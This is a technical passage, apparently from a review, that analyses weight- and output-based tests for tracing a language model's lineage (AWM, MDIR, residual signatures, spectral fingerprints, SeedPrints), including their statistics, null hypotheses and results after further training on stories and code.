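Other disguises rotate the outputs of the query and key matrices. Recovering such a rotation would require estimating up to 4,096 × 4,096 extra numbers per matrix in a model like Llama 2 7B, which would make it easy to fit a false match. CKA avoids this problem because rotations on that side of the matrix don't affect it. On the other side, each row corresponds to a channel, and CKA depends on the rows being in the same order in both models, so the channels need to be matched first.

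The unbiased version of CKA matters too. Ordinary CKA gives unrelated tables a positive score, partly because it includes each row's similarity with itself. For independent random tables with m rows and p columns, the expected score is approximately

p / (m + p).

Two unrelated square matrices would therefore score about 0.5. The unbiased version sets the self-similarities to zero and applies two further corrections, so unrelated random matrices score zero on average. Across 45 pairs of independent seven-billion-parameter models, AWM's scores averaged 0.0049, with a maximum of 0.015.

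The same formula shows a weakness in REEF, which uses ordinary CKA on only 200 samples. With 4,096 channels, purely random activity would score about 0.95. REEF's scores for unrelated models are usually much lower because real activity varies mostly along a few strong directions, but the bias still makes a high score harder to interpret.

AWM does not use the value and output matrices or the feed-forward matrices, which contain most of the weights in models like Llama 2. Training that changes only those parts should have no effect on the AWM score. But if training or a new tokenizer changes the embedding table so much that step 3 pairs the wrong channels, the score will collapse even if every query and key matrix is intact. In an ordinary descendant the channels are still in their original order, so an investigator with no reason to suspect a disguise could skip the matching.

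### MDIR and its p-value

Zhang and Goldstein's matrix-driven test, MDIR, also starts with the embeddings. Let E and E′ be the two models' embedding tables, restricted to shared tokens, with n channels each. Each entry of the n × n matrix EᵀE′ measures how strongly a channel in one table corresponds to a channel in the other.

Any such grid can be split into a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a stretch. MDIR discards the stretch and keeps the rotation, U, which is the one that best maps one table onto the other. If the tables are identical, U is the identity matrix. If someone has shuffled the channels, U is a permutation matrix. After further training it is only approximately either of these, so MDIR uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the permutation P that fits best, and measures the fit by the trace

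c = Tr(PUᵀ).

When P is the identity, c is the sum of U's diagonal entries. A perfect match gives c = n.

MDIR's trace withstands random changes much better than the weight cosine does. In Zhang and Goldstein's noise experiment, noise as large as the original entries cut the weight cosine of Qwen3-0.6B-Base to 0.707 and REEF's CKA to 0.582, but MDIR's trace was still 1,022 out of a possible 1,024. Each entry in EᵀE′ sums over all shared tokens, so most of the random noise cancels. Changes from training are partly systematic, so they won't cancel as well.

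To turn c into a p-value, Zhang and Goldstein assume that if two models are unrelated, every rotation U is equally likely. The trace of a random rotation is close to a standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, no matter how large n is. For one permutation chosen in advance, the probability of a trace of at least c is then roughly exp(−c²/2). But MDIR searches all n! possible orders and keeps the best, so it multiplies the probability by the number of orders:

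p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2).

Their experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to relearn its embeddings from zero, shows how this works. The model has 896 channels, and the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199.3. At the end of training the trace was 325.9, so

ln p ≤ 5,199.3 − 325.9²/2 = 5,199.3 − 53,105.4 = −47,906.1.

Dividing by 2.3026 to convert to powers of ten gives about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁵. The published value is 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, and the difference comes from rounding the trace.

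After the first 1.64 billion tokens, the trace c was 94.5. Half its square is 4,465.1, which is smaller than 5,199.3, so the bound is about 10³¹⁹. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no evidence either way. The bound equals 1 when c²/2 is 5,199.3, at a trace of about 101.97. A trace only slightly larger, 102.04, already gives a p-value of 0.001.

Even at 94.5, a trace of the original model was still visible. The best permutation put 110 of the 896 channels back in their original positions. If the models were unrelated and all orders were equally likely, about one channel would land in its own place by chance, and the probability of 110 or more would be at most 1/110!, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁸. The factor of n! protects the test against a deliberate shuffle, but here it caused the test to miss a match that simply counting the channels in their original positions would have found. Without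 reason to suspect a shuffle, a "not significant" result from MDIR is weak evidence that the trace has gone.

The extreme p-values should also be read with some caution, because they assume that all rotations are equally likely. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one embedding table consists of fresh random numbers, but not for two trained tables, which might share some structure because both models learned from human text. In their control experiment, models with different seeds showed no significant match even after training on the same data, which supports the assumption. The formula also leaves out a constant factor and is exact only as n becomes very large. These details hardly matter at 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ but could matter near the break-even point.

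MDIR can then compare the layers using the rotation it found in the embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein used this to show that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24, as SOLAR's developers had reported. Of the six methods they compare, only MDIR and SeedPrints, which feeds random tokens to both models, produce p-values.

AWM and MDIR both begin with the embeddings, so continued training on a narrow corpus should disrupt these tests relatively little. In models with separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, the input-table row for a token that never occurs in the new text gets no gradient. Weight decay shortens that row but doesn't change its direction. TinyStories uses only a small part of a typical vocabulary, so many rows would keep their original direction. A large code corpus contains a much wider range of tokens and would change more of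 the table. In models that use one table for both purposes, every row changes, because training also lowers the probability of tokens that don't occur.

### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury's test reads the feed-forward weights, which AWM leaves out. It first computes the product M = W_out W_in for each block. Reordering the neurons, or scaling up one neuron's input weights and scaling down its output weights by the same factor, leaves M unchanged, so the test doesn't need to search for the original order. Re-Basin, which searches for it, was equally accurate in their experiments but took 76 times as long on small GPT-2 models.

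The next step removes the strong diagonal that training builds in all these networks. With d channels, the centered matrix is

R = M − (trace of M / d) × I,

where I is the identity matrix. Consider two invented models with two channels each:

A = [−3, 1; 0, −3] and B = [−3, 0; 1, −3],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Flattened into vectors, they have a cosine of 18/19, or 0.95, almost entirely because of the shared −3s. Subtracting the identity part leaves [0, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 0], whose cosine is zero. Only the part specific to each model remains.

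The test makes this comparison between every block in one model and every block in the other, gives less weight to blocks with an unusually weak diagonal, and finds the best one-to-one pairing. The final score is the average over the pairs. Both models must have the same number of blocks and channels. Llama and similar models have a third feed-forward matrix, the gate, which this product leaves out.

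Any training that substantially changes the feed-forward matrices should lower the score, and the score should fall faster than the cosine of either matrix because M is the product of two. If the changes were random, Code Llama's score of 0.336 with Llama 2 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.58 for each matrix. That score is still very distinctive because unrelated models score close to zero. According to Thakur and Khoury's text, all seven unrelated models score below 0.00005 in absolute value, although their table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. Even the larger figure is hundreds of times lower than Code Llama's score.

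Someone could exploit two weaknesses. The first is that the score depends on the order of the channels. The learned scales in models like Llama rule out arbitrary rotations of the channels as a disguise, but the analysis in *AWM* shows that reordering the channels works if their scales move with them. Reordering would rearrange the entries of M and destroy the match. Thakur and Khoury tested shuffled neurons but not shuffled channels. Matching the channels first, as AWM does, should fix the problem.

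The second is that someone can train the signature away. Thakur and Khoury optimized changes to a small network to lower its score while preserving its outputs. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's loss by only 1.5%, and lowering it clearly below that level raised the loss by 12%. HuRef's penalty experiment had suggested that removing the resemblance would ruin the model, but evidently a model can lose its signature and still be useful. The small network had just 64 channels, so the increase in loss could be quite different for a large language model.

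### Spectral fingerprints

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much it stretches them. A spectral fingerprint keeps these values, or the shape of their distribution, and discards the directions. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. Reordering the matrix's rows or columns, or multiplying it by a rotation on either side, leaves the singular values unchanged.

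GhostSpec takes this approach with attention matrices. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), such spectral fingerprints come from products of attention matrices that stay the same under changes to the weights that don't affect what the model computes. SELF, by Zhang and Zheng, uses both the singular values and the eigenvalues (a related set of numbers for square matrices) of the attention weights, and trains a neural network to compare them.

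The standard-deviation profile is a simple fingerprint of the same kind. When a matrix's entries average zero, the square of their standard deviation equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of entries. Yoon and colleagues therefore summarize each matrix's singular values with one number, while a full spectral fingerprint keeps thousands.

Methods that compare only singular values discard the directions in the weight matrices, which may be the best evidence of lineage. Two large random matrices of the same size and scale have almost identical singular values even though their directions are unrelated, so before training the seed can hardly be identified from the singular values. Training makes the distribution of singular values more distinctive, but later training can change it again, and similar training may produce similar distributions in unrelated models. A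 match between singular values is therefore more ambiguous than a match between thousands of individual channels.

Thakur and Khoury compared the singular values of individual weight matrices as one of their baselines. This separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 1.0 on small feed-forward networks, but only 0.73 on small GPT-2 models. When they rescaled the neurons of the feed-forward networks by factors between 0.5 and 2, the AUC fell to zero, meaning that every unrelated pair scored higher than every related one. Products like those in GhostSpec are designed to avoid this rescaling problem, but they don't recover the directions that singular values discard. Zhang and Goldstein suggest using functions of singular values only as preliminary indicators of similarity.

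The table compares the methods as their designers describe them. "Shared tokens" means a test can compare models with different tokenizers if enough tokens appear in both vocabularies.

| Method | Part of the model read | Needs inputs? | Works across tokenizers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine (PCS) | All weights, position by position | No | Only if it leaves out the embeddings | Score |
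| HuRef (ICS) | Products of attention, feed-forward and embedding matrices | No | Yes | Score |
| REEF | Activity, usually at one layer | Yes | Yes | Score |
| Standard-deviation profile | Spread of entries in each attention matrix | No | Yes | Score |
| AWM | Embeddings, then query and key matrices | No | Shared tokens | Score |
| MDIR | Embeddings, then other matrices if needed | No | Shared tokens | p-value |
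| Centered residual signatures | Products of feed-forward matrices | No | Yes | Score; p-value if there are enough controls |
| Spectral fingerprints | Singular values of attention matrices or their products | No | Yes | Score |

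## Does the random starting point survive pretraining itself?

Lineage tests usually start from a trained ancestor. The hardest case is an untrained network, whose weights are still the random numbers generated from the seed. Could someone match those numbers to the model after its first full pretraining?

Matching a pretrained network to its random starting point should be harder than matching Code Llama to Llama 2. Weight decay shrinks the initial weights, and training has no reason to rebuild them because they contain nothing useful. Pretraining also takes some of its largest steps early. Still, experiments on small networks found a match to the starting point after roughly five to twelve billion tokens of training. In the networks' outputs, however, the trace is so faint that the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical analysis.

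### Why an untrained network has preferences

An untrained network can predict some tokens far more often than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens to a small untrained GPT-2-style network. The most common top prediction appeared 58.5 times as often as random draws would produce. In a larger version with 1.2 billion weights, the most common top prediction was one token with seed 42, in 4–6% of sequences, and a different token with seed 43, in 5–10%. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely, each would be the top prediction in 0.002% of sequences.

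The bias starts in the feed-forward layers. ReLU, a simple version of the function that these layers apply to each neuron, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Every neuron's activity is then zero or above for any input, so the activities for any two inputs share a common part. The layer's random output matrix maps this part to one direction in the residual stream, and a different seed gives a different direction.

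Li and colleagues calculated the size of the effect in a simplified network. Two independent random inputs start with an average cosine similarity of zero. After one ReLU layer the average is 1/π, or 0.32, and after two it is 0.49. With tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, the average stays at zero.

Attention strengthens the bias because it averages over tokens. If any two token vectors have a cosine of ρ, the averages of two sequences of T tokens have a cosine of

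ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T).

As T grows, the parts that differ between tokens cancel and the common part remains. With ρ = 1/π and 128 tokens, the formula gives 0.98, which matches the simulation. In a more realistic 12-layer network, the final states for different random inputs had an average cosine of 0.46. Removing attention lowered it to 0.25, and removing the feed-forward layers lowered it almost to zero.

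The favourite token is usually the one whose output vector lies closest to this common direction. That held in 76% of 100 untrained networks.

The bias is much weaker in LLaMA-style networks, where the favourite token ranked first in only 0.06–0.09% of sequences. With seed 42, the favourite was also a different token at each of the three sequence lengths. A single favourite token would therefore make a poor fingerprint for these models.

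### The SeedPrints test

SeedPrints, the test that Tong and colleagues developed, combines evidence from many outputs. It has seven steps:

1. Generate a large set of random input sequences. Each position holds a vector of random numbers in place of a real token's embedding, so neither model can have memorized the input.
2. Run the sequences through both models and record an output vector for each. This can be the final hidden state (the activity after the last layer) or the logits (the scores for every possible next token).
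3. For each model, average every output dimension over all the inputs and list the dimensions with the lowest averages.
4. Keep only the dimensions that appear on both lists.
5. For each input, convert the values on these dimensions into shares that add up to one, so that only relative preferences matter.
6. For each dimension, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' shares across all the inputs.
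7. Calculate the same number of correlations between two tables of simulated Gaussian noise. If the models' correlations are significantly higher than these, with p below 0.01, count the models as related.

Step 3 uses the lowest averages because training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. Tong and colleagues argue that the low end therefore stays more stable. The comparison in step 7 uses a t-test or a Mann–Whitney U test, two standard ways to check whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another.

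The rank correlation is Kendall's tau. For every pair of inputs, it records whether both models put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose one model's shares on a dimension rank four inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other's rank them 1, 2, 4, 3. The models agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

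The correlation between an untrained model and its later checkpoints was only about 0.006. If this is Kendall's tau, the two models put a pair of inputs in the same order 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 10,000 inputs, tau varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0067, so the relation couldn't be detected from any single dimension.

Averaging over dimensions can distinguish a small correlation from noise. If 20 shared dimensions were independent, a mean correlation of 0.006 would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the noise sample, for a p-value of about 0.002. With 50 independent dimensions, it would be 4.5 standard deviations above, for a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

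### Four seeds, one corpus

Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer LLaMA-style and Qwen-style networks from four seeds (42, 123, 1000 and 2000). Each network trained on the same roughly 10 billion tokens of OpenWebText in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The table gives the range of p-values across both statistical tests and all four comparisons of each kind.

| Comparison | LLaMA-style, logits | LLaMA-style, hidden state | Qwen-style, logits | Qwen-style, hidden state |
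|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks, different seeds | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.68 | 0.21 to 0.97 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| Untrained network and the model trained from it | 0.001 to 0.007 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.002 | 10⁻²⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Untrained network and a model trained from another seed | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.035 to 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.81 | 0.026 to 0.29 |

Every trained model matched its own starting point at the 0.01 cutoff, and none matched another seed's. This suggests that identical training did not make the models converge on one set of preferences, since an untrained network should then have matched every trained model about equally well. The result goes further than the finding by Suzuki and colleagues that generated text can distinguish models trained on the same data, because distinguishing two models does not connect either one to its random start.

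Tong and colleagues also used checkpoints from the middle of training as the ancestor, and later models from the same run matched all of them. Li and colleagues followed a network with seed 42 through one pass over OpenWebText and compared its correlations with those of a network trained from seed 123. The correlations for the true descendant were higher throughout, but the two distributions overlapped. The comparison is useful support because the control was a real trained network.

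### The older tests on the same pairs

Tong and colleagues ran four older tests on the LLaMA-style networks, comparing each untrained network with its own trained version. The weight cosine was 0.58 for every seed, and HuRef's ICS was about 0.19. REEF gave 0.33 to 0.38, and the standard-deviation profile ranged from −0.34 to 0.15. Tong and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.8 for all four tests, so they counted every result as a failure.

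That verdict is too harsh for the weight cosine and ICS, which might have identified all four pairs with a better cutoff. The comparison lists scores only for true pairs, so we can't tell whether 0.58 is higher than an unrelated network would score. In the researchers' later experiments, LLaMA-style models from different seeds had weight cosines of 0.30 to 0.33 and ICS scores below 0.03. Those controls had more training than the networks here, so they are only a rough guide.

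A cosine of 0.3 between unrelated models is high, since independent random numbers would give almost zero. The learned scales are a likely cause. They normally start at 1 in every network, while a typical random weight is about 0.02. A network with 12 layers and 768 channels has two sets of scales per layer and one at the end, or 25 × 768 = 19,200 scales in total. These contribute 19,200 to the squared length of the weight vector, and 100 million weights of size 0.02 contribute 40,000. Two untrained networks with different seeds would then have a cosine of 19,200/59,200, or 0.32. The exact value depends on the size of the network, but some of the 0.58 probably also comes from these scales rather than the seed.

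The standard-deviation profile was unlikely to work here because, before training, matrices of a given type have nearly the same standard deviation in every layer. Normalizing the profile magnifies the tiny random differences between layers, and training then replaces those differences with a real pattern.

### Is simulated noise a fair comparison?

SeedPrints calculates its p-values from simulated noise, so the p-values are accurate only if unrelated real models correlate no more than noise does. There are two reasons to doubt this.

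Training on similar text makes models behave alike. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave models 250 short prompts, most of them about factual knowledge, and compared the top 20 tokens near each model's final layer. The average overlap was 0.48 for three Pythia models, which were trained on identical data but shared no weights, and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. The similarity between two of the Pythia models appeared within the first 1% of training, before either could answer many of the questions.

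SeedPrints uses random vectors partly to avoid such effects, and Wu and colleagues' result for ordinary prompts may not hold for meaningless input. But the signal is only about 0.006, so even a slight tendency for trained models to respond similarly to noise could matter.

The other reason is that the test treats the correlations on different dimensions as independent. The simulated dimensions are independent, but the activity of real networks often varies mostly along a few directions. Suppose 50 correlated dimensions carry only as much information as 10 independent ones. The average correlation between unrelated models would then vary more than the test assumes, and about 9% of unrelated pairs would get a p-value below 0.01, instead of the intended 1%.

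The published results give some grounds for concern about the hidden-state test. If the test is accurate, p-values for unrelated models should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about half below 0.5. In the four-seed experiments, Tong and colleagues report 16 hidden-state t-tests on pairs with different seeds, and 15 gave p-values below 0.5. The logit results for the same pairs are much closer to an even split, with seven below 0.5 and nine above. Four more hidden-state t-tests, on models that had trained further on other text, weaken the pattern a little because three gave values above 0.5, but 16 of the 20 are still below.

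The lowest hidden-state p-values come from comparing an untrained network with a model trained from another seed. Three of those eight t-tests gave p-values of 0.026, 0.035 and 0.036, although an accurate test should give a value below 0.05 only one time in twenty when the models are unrelated. The comparisons reuse the same few models, so they are not independent, and some of this could be luck. None of the eight values fell below the 0.01 cutoff. But Li and colleagues, who report the same figures, explain that each is an average over ten draws of simulated noise, so some of the draws behind the 0.026 may well have fallen below 0.01.

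The hidden-state version therefore probably raises more false alarms than its 1% cutoff implies, but there are too few controls to tell how many more. Even if all 20 comparisons had been independent, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. This matters little for a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ but much more for p-values between 0.001 and 0.01, such as Code Llama's.

Results on a larger set of public models are more reassuring. Tong and colleagues ran SeedPrints on LeafBench, a benchmark with 58 models and 696 comparisons. At the best cutoff, which they report as p = 0.01, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.992, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8%. However, many of the unrelated pairs in this benchmark come from different companies and have different designs. Pairs of models that differ only in their seed are a harder test, and there is still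 little evidence on them.

### What the later versions add

Li and colleagues tried to check the null directly by comparing about 2,500 pairs of untrained networks with different seeds on 10,000 random inputs. The correlations closely followed a bell curve centred on zero. This is decent evidence that untrained networks resemble noise on average, but it doesn't address trained networks, which might have learned similar responses. The bell curve also doesn't establish the false-alarm rate, which would require running the complete test on every pair and counting how often it gave a p-value below 0.01.

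Their version of the test selects the dimensions with the highest averages, not the lowest as in the original, and also applies this selection to the simulated noise. The second change is sensible because choosing dimensions can itself affect the correlations. Yet the hidden-state p-values for the seed experiments match those in the original paper to every printed digit. Two different selection rules would almost never produce exactly the same numbers, so these results can't count as independent confirmation of the revised procedure.

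The final version of SeedPrints appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract describes the initial biases as "weak in magnitude" but still detectable after prolonged training. Another version of the abstract mentions tests on "large-scale pretraining trajectories" and says older methods become unreliable there. That claim is considerably broader than the original experiments could support, since they used 10 billion tokens and developers now commonly pretrain on trillions. Neither abstract reports how much the correlation changes over a long run. Neither mentions a null based on trained, unrelated models, so the criticism of the null still stands.

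A better null could be built without training another model. Zhu and colleagues' method of reshuffling a model's neurons could be adapted to the channels of the residual stream. A reshuffled copy of the ancestor would have exactly the same abilities and the same correlations among its outputs, but its channels would no longer line up with the descendant's. Running SeedPrints on a few hundred such copies would show how high the hidden-state score can go without a shared start.

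### Two seeds and two corpora

Zhang and Goldstein independently tested the same idea using weights instead of outputs. They trained four models with 291 million parameters each, one for each combination of two random seeds and two corpora. One corpus was 12.05 billion tokens of general web text from DCLM, and the other was 4.61 billion tokens of mathematical text from OpenWebMath-ProX. All four models had the same 12-layer design and tokenizer.

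This design separates the effect of the seed from the effect of the data. The four models form six pairs:

| Pairs | Same seed? | Same corpus? | Significant match between embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |

Zhang and Goldstein compared the embedding tables with MDIR, their channel-alignment test. In both same-seed pairs, one model had trained on general web pages and the other on mathematics. Both pairs still showed a clear diagonal pattern, meaning each channel in one model lined up with the same channel in the other. Models with different seeds showed no significant match, even after training on the same corpus.

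In one respect this is a harder test than matching a model to its own starting point, because both models in each pair had moved away from the shared random weights. If each had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the starting point, and their changes were unrelated, their cosine similarity with each other would be 0.58², or about 0.34.

The training was also fairly intense for its length, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.002. Each step used about 393,000 tokens, so the web-text models took roughly 31,000 steps and the mathematics models about 12,000. With a typical weight decay of 0.1, only about 13% of the random starting weights' contribution would remain in the web-text models, and 46% in the mathematics models.

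However, a random start is more likely to survive in the embedding table than in other weights, because a token that rarely appears in the training text may keep much of its original random vector. A corpus of mathematics probably leaves many tokens almost unused, so the match could come largely from rare tokens, and much less of the random start may survive in the layers that do most of the computation. Repeating the comparison separately for common and rare tokens would test whether the match comes mainly from the rare ones.

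The results for the attention matrices were less clear. They showed block-shaped patterns even when the models had different seeds, although the p-values were not significant. Zhang and Goldstein suggest that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features. The embeddings matched only when the models shared a seed, which is good evidence that the effect of a random start can survive a few billion tokens of training on quite different material. The experiment used only two seeds and one small model design, so it can't show how long the match would last in a much larger model or over trillions of tokens.

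## What happened when one model was trained further on stories and on code?

Tong and colleagues took a small model that had finished training on web pages, trained it further on either children's stories or source code, and checked whether SeedPrints and four older tests could still link the result to the original. SeedPrints linked every descendant, and none of the controls, to the ancestor. They report that the older tests all failed on code, but that is true of only one of their two model designs, and even there the weight cosine and ICS separated the descendant from the control quite clearly.

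### The models and the controls

The ancestor was a 12-layer network that started from seed 1000 and was trained on OpenWebText. The researchers made two descendants by continuing its training on TinyStories and, separately, on The Stack. For controls with the same training data but a different origin, they took a network of the same design that started from seed 123 and was trained on OpenWebText in a different order, then continued its training on each of the same two corpora. They compared all four models with the ancestor and ran the experiment with both a LLaMA-style and a Qwen-style design.

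These controls are strict because the descendant and its control both trained on web pages and then on the same stories or code. A test that detected only the training text would give them the same score. A control that had also trained on the web pages in the ancestor's order would have been slightly stricter.

The table's SeedPrints column gives p-values from the Mann–Whitney U test on the hidden states, and a value below 0.01 counts as a match. The other columns give similarity scores, and "profile" is the standard-deviation profile of the attention matrices.

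| Design | Further training | Model compared with the ancestor | SeedPrints p | Weight cosine | ICS | Profile | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | Stories | Descendant | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.999 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-style | Stories | Control | 0.902 | 0.332 | 0.012 | 0.950 | 0.658 |
| LLaMA-style | Code | Descendant | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.585 | 0.123 | 0.489 | 0.557 |
| LLaMA-style | Code | Control | 0.831 | 0.301 | 0.026 | 0.445 | 0.580 |
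| Qwen-style | Stories | Descendant | 5 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 0.999 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.957 |
| Qwen-style | Stories | Control | 0.065 | 0.328 | 0.039 | 0.913 | 0.199 |
| Qwen-style | Code | Descendant | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.313 |
| Qwen-style | Code | Control | 0.491 | 0.328 | 0.038 | 0.916 | 0.255 |

### How clear is the SeedPrints result?

Tong and colleagues also ran SeedPrints with a t-test and on the logits, and every version classified the models the same way. The largest p-value for any descendant was 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the smallest for any control was the 0.065 in the table. Several of the descendants' p-values were so small that the software recorded them as zero.

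SeedPrints compares real models with simulated noise, which may be a poor stand-in for unrelated trained models. This hardly matters when the p-value is 10⁻⁶⁹, but two control results add to the doubt about the noise. On the logits, the t-test gave p = 1.000 for the LLaMA-style control trained on stories and p = 0.999 for the Qwen-style control trained on code. The test detects only correlations higher than the noise, so a p-value this close to 1 means that the correlations were about three standard deviations or more below it. If the noise were a good model of unrelated networks, that would be as rare as a p-value of 0.001. If the correlations for unrelated networks can be that far below the noise, they can presumably also be that far above it, and SeedPrints would then classify the networks as related.

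Only one descendant scored low enough for this to be a concern. The Qwen-style model trained on stories had a logit p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on the t-test, or 5.7 standard deviations above the noise. That is weaker evidence if unrelated models sometimes land three standard deviations away. Its hidden-state p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁷¹, so the match itself isn't in doubt.

It is tempting to read the change from 10⁻⁸⁸ on stories to 10⁻⁶⁹ on code, in the LLaMA-style models, as the trace fading. It may not be. The U test uses only the order of the correlations, so it reaches a ceiling once every real correlation exceeds every simulated one. With k shared dimensions and k simulated ones, the ceiling is about

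√(1.5k) standard deviations.

A p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ corresponds to 17.5 standard deviations, which requires at least 205 shared dimensions. A p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ requires about 265. The whole difference between the p-values could therefore come from how many dimensions appeared on both models' lists, even if those dimensions correlate equally strongly in both cases. In the Qwen-style models, the code descendant had the smaller p-value instead.

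### A cutoff borrowed from REEF

For the older tests, Tong and colleagues again used a cutoff of 0.8, taken from the REEF paper. With that cutoff, all four tests missed the LLaMA-style descendant trained on code, and nine of the 32 verdicts in the whole table were wrong.

Ranking the models gives a very different result. Across the four pairs, the descendant scored higher than its control in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was REEF on the LLaMA-style models trained on code, where the control scored 0.580 and the descendant 0.557.

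The weight cosine and ICS performed best. On the hardest pair, the descendant's weight cosine was almost twice the control's (0.585 against 0.301), and its ICS was nearly five times as high (0.123 against 0.026). Any weight-cosine cutoff between 0.34 and 0.58 would have classified all eight models correctly, and so would any ICS cutoff between 0.04 and 0.12. Both measures therefore contained enough information to tell these descendants from the controls. But it's easy to find a good cutoff after seeing the scores, so these ranges may not carry over to other models.

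A cutoff of 0.8 makes little sense for ICS in particular, because products of matrices lose their similarity to the originals faster than the weights themselves do. If each of four factors had a cosine of 0.585 with its original, the product would have a cosine of roughly 0.585⁴, or 0.117, which is close to the measured 0.123. The agreement is probably partly luck, because the factors don't change at the same rate. Still, a true descendant whose weights have changed this much should score about this low, so a test with a cutoff of 0.8 will miss it.

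Tong and colleagues argue that calibrating a threshold is infeasible in most practical cases, and that SeedPrints avoids the problem because it gives a p-value. They have a point, since an investigator who suspects a seven-billion-parameter model can't train a matched control for it, and most people would use a fixed threshold instead. But their experiment did include matched controls, and the 0.8 rule ignores them. Investigators could also use the reshuffled copies that Zhu and colleagues use, which would show what the weight cosine looks like without a shared origin, without any training. SeedPrints depends on a calibration too, since its p-values are only as good as the simulated noise.

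Tong and colleagues' own results on public models support the same criticism. On the LeafBench benchmark, where they varied the cutoff instead of fixing it, ICS had an AUC of 0.994, the standard-deviation profile 0.995, and SeedPrints 0.992.

With one control per pair, the ranking alone is weak evidence, because an unrelated model would beat a single control half the time. The size of the gap is stronger evidence for the weight cosine. All four controls scored between 0.301 and 0.332, a baseline probably due to the learned scales. An unrelated model of the same design should also score near this baseline and seems unlikely to reach 0.585.

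### Do the older tests follow the subject matter?

The older tests worked after further training on TinyStories, which is fairly close to OpenWebText, but not after further training on The Stack, which is very different. Tong and colleagues conclude from this that the older tests "largely track domain similarity rather than lineage identity".

The controls allow a more direct check because they share no weights with the ancestor, so only the training text can raise or lower their scores. If a test responds to subject matter, a control should look more like the ancestor after training on stories than after training on code.

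This effect is tiny for the weight cosine. The LLaMA-style control scored 0.332 after stories and 0.301 after code, and the Qwen-style control scored 0.328 after both. ICS shows no such effect, as the LLaMA-style control scored higher after code (0.026) than after stories (0.012). Lineage makes a much bigger difference, with the descendant's weight cosine between 0.28 and 0.67 higher than the control's within each pair.

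Comparing across the two corpora leads to the same conclusion. The LLaMA-style control trained on stories stayed closer to the ancestor's subject matter than the descendant trained on code did, so it should have scored higher if subject matter counted for more than lineage. It scored lower on both tests, with a weight cosine of 0.332 against the descendant's 0.585 and an ICS of 0.012 against 0.123. The domain explanation is therefore wrong for these two tests.

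It fits the standard-deviation profile better, at least in the LLaMA-style models. Switching from stories to code in those models lowered the control's score from 0.950 to 0.445 and the descendant's from 1.000 to 0.489. The corpus therefore changed the score by about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for lineage. Code training seems to have determined the final profile regardless of the model's origin.

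The Qwen-style models don't fit this explanation. The Stack is just as far from web pages for them, yet the profile score was 0.999 for the code descendant and 0.916 for its control, almost the same as after stories. If the profile simply measured domain similarity, both scores should have dropped. More likely, it reflects how much training has changed the relative sizes of the layers, and the Qwen-style models had not trained enough on code for this to show. The descendant scored higher than the control in all four pairs, by between 0.04 and 0.09. A gap that small is useful only with a matched control, because scores between unrelated models range from 0.45 to 0.95.

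REEF's results come closest to what Tong and colleagues describe. After the code training, the Qwen-style descendant's weights had hardly changed, with a cosine of 0.995 to its ancestor's, but its REEF score was 0.313, barely above the control's 0.255. An investigator who used only REEF would have concluded that this nearly unchanged copy was unrelated. Perhaps the slight change in the weights was enough to alter how this small network processes REEF's English questions. After the story training, REEF clearly separated the two, with 0.957 for the descendant and 0.199 for the control.

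Training on code does not always have this effect. Tong and colleagues report a REEF score of 0.995 between Llama 2 and Code Llama, which was trained further on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. Code Llama is a far larger model, and its training mix included some ordinary English, which may have kept its handling of English questions stable. The difference between 0.313 and 0.995 also suggests that subject matter alone doesn't determine the score.

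### How far did the weights move?

The weight cosine gives a rough idea of how much each run changed the model. If the change is at right angles to the original weights, the formula cos = 1/√(1 + r²) gives its size relative to them:

r = √(1/cos² − 1).

Of the two models trained on code, the LLaMA-style one has a cosine of 0.585, which gives r = 1.4, and the Qwen-style one has a cosine of 0.995, which gives r = 0.1. Both story-trained models have a cosine of 0.999, which gives r = 0.045, although rounding makes this value of r uncertain by about a quarter.

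The estimate for the LLaMA-style model is crude, partly because unrelated models already score 0.3. Suppose that this floor comes from weights that are nearly the same in every network, such as the learned scales, and that they barely changed. The remaining weights would then need a cosine of

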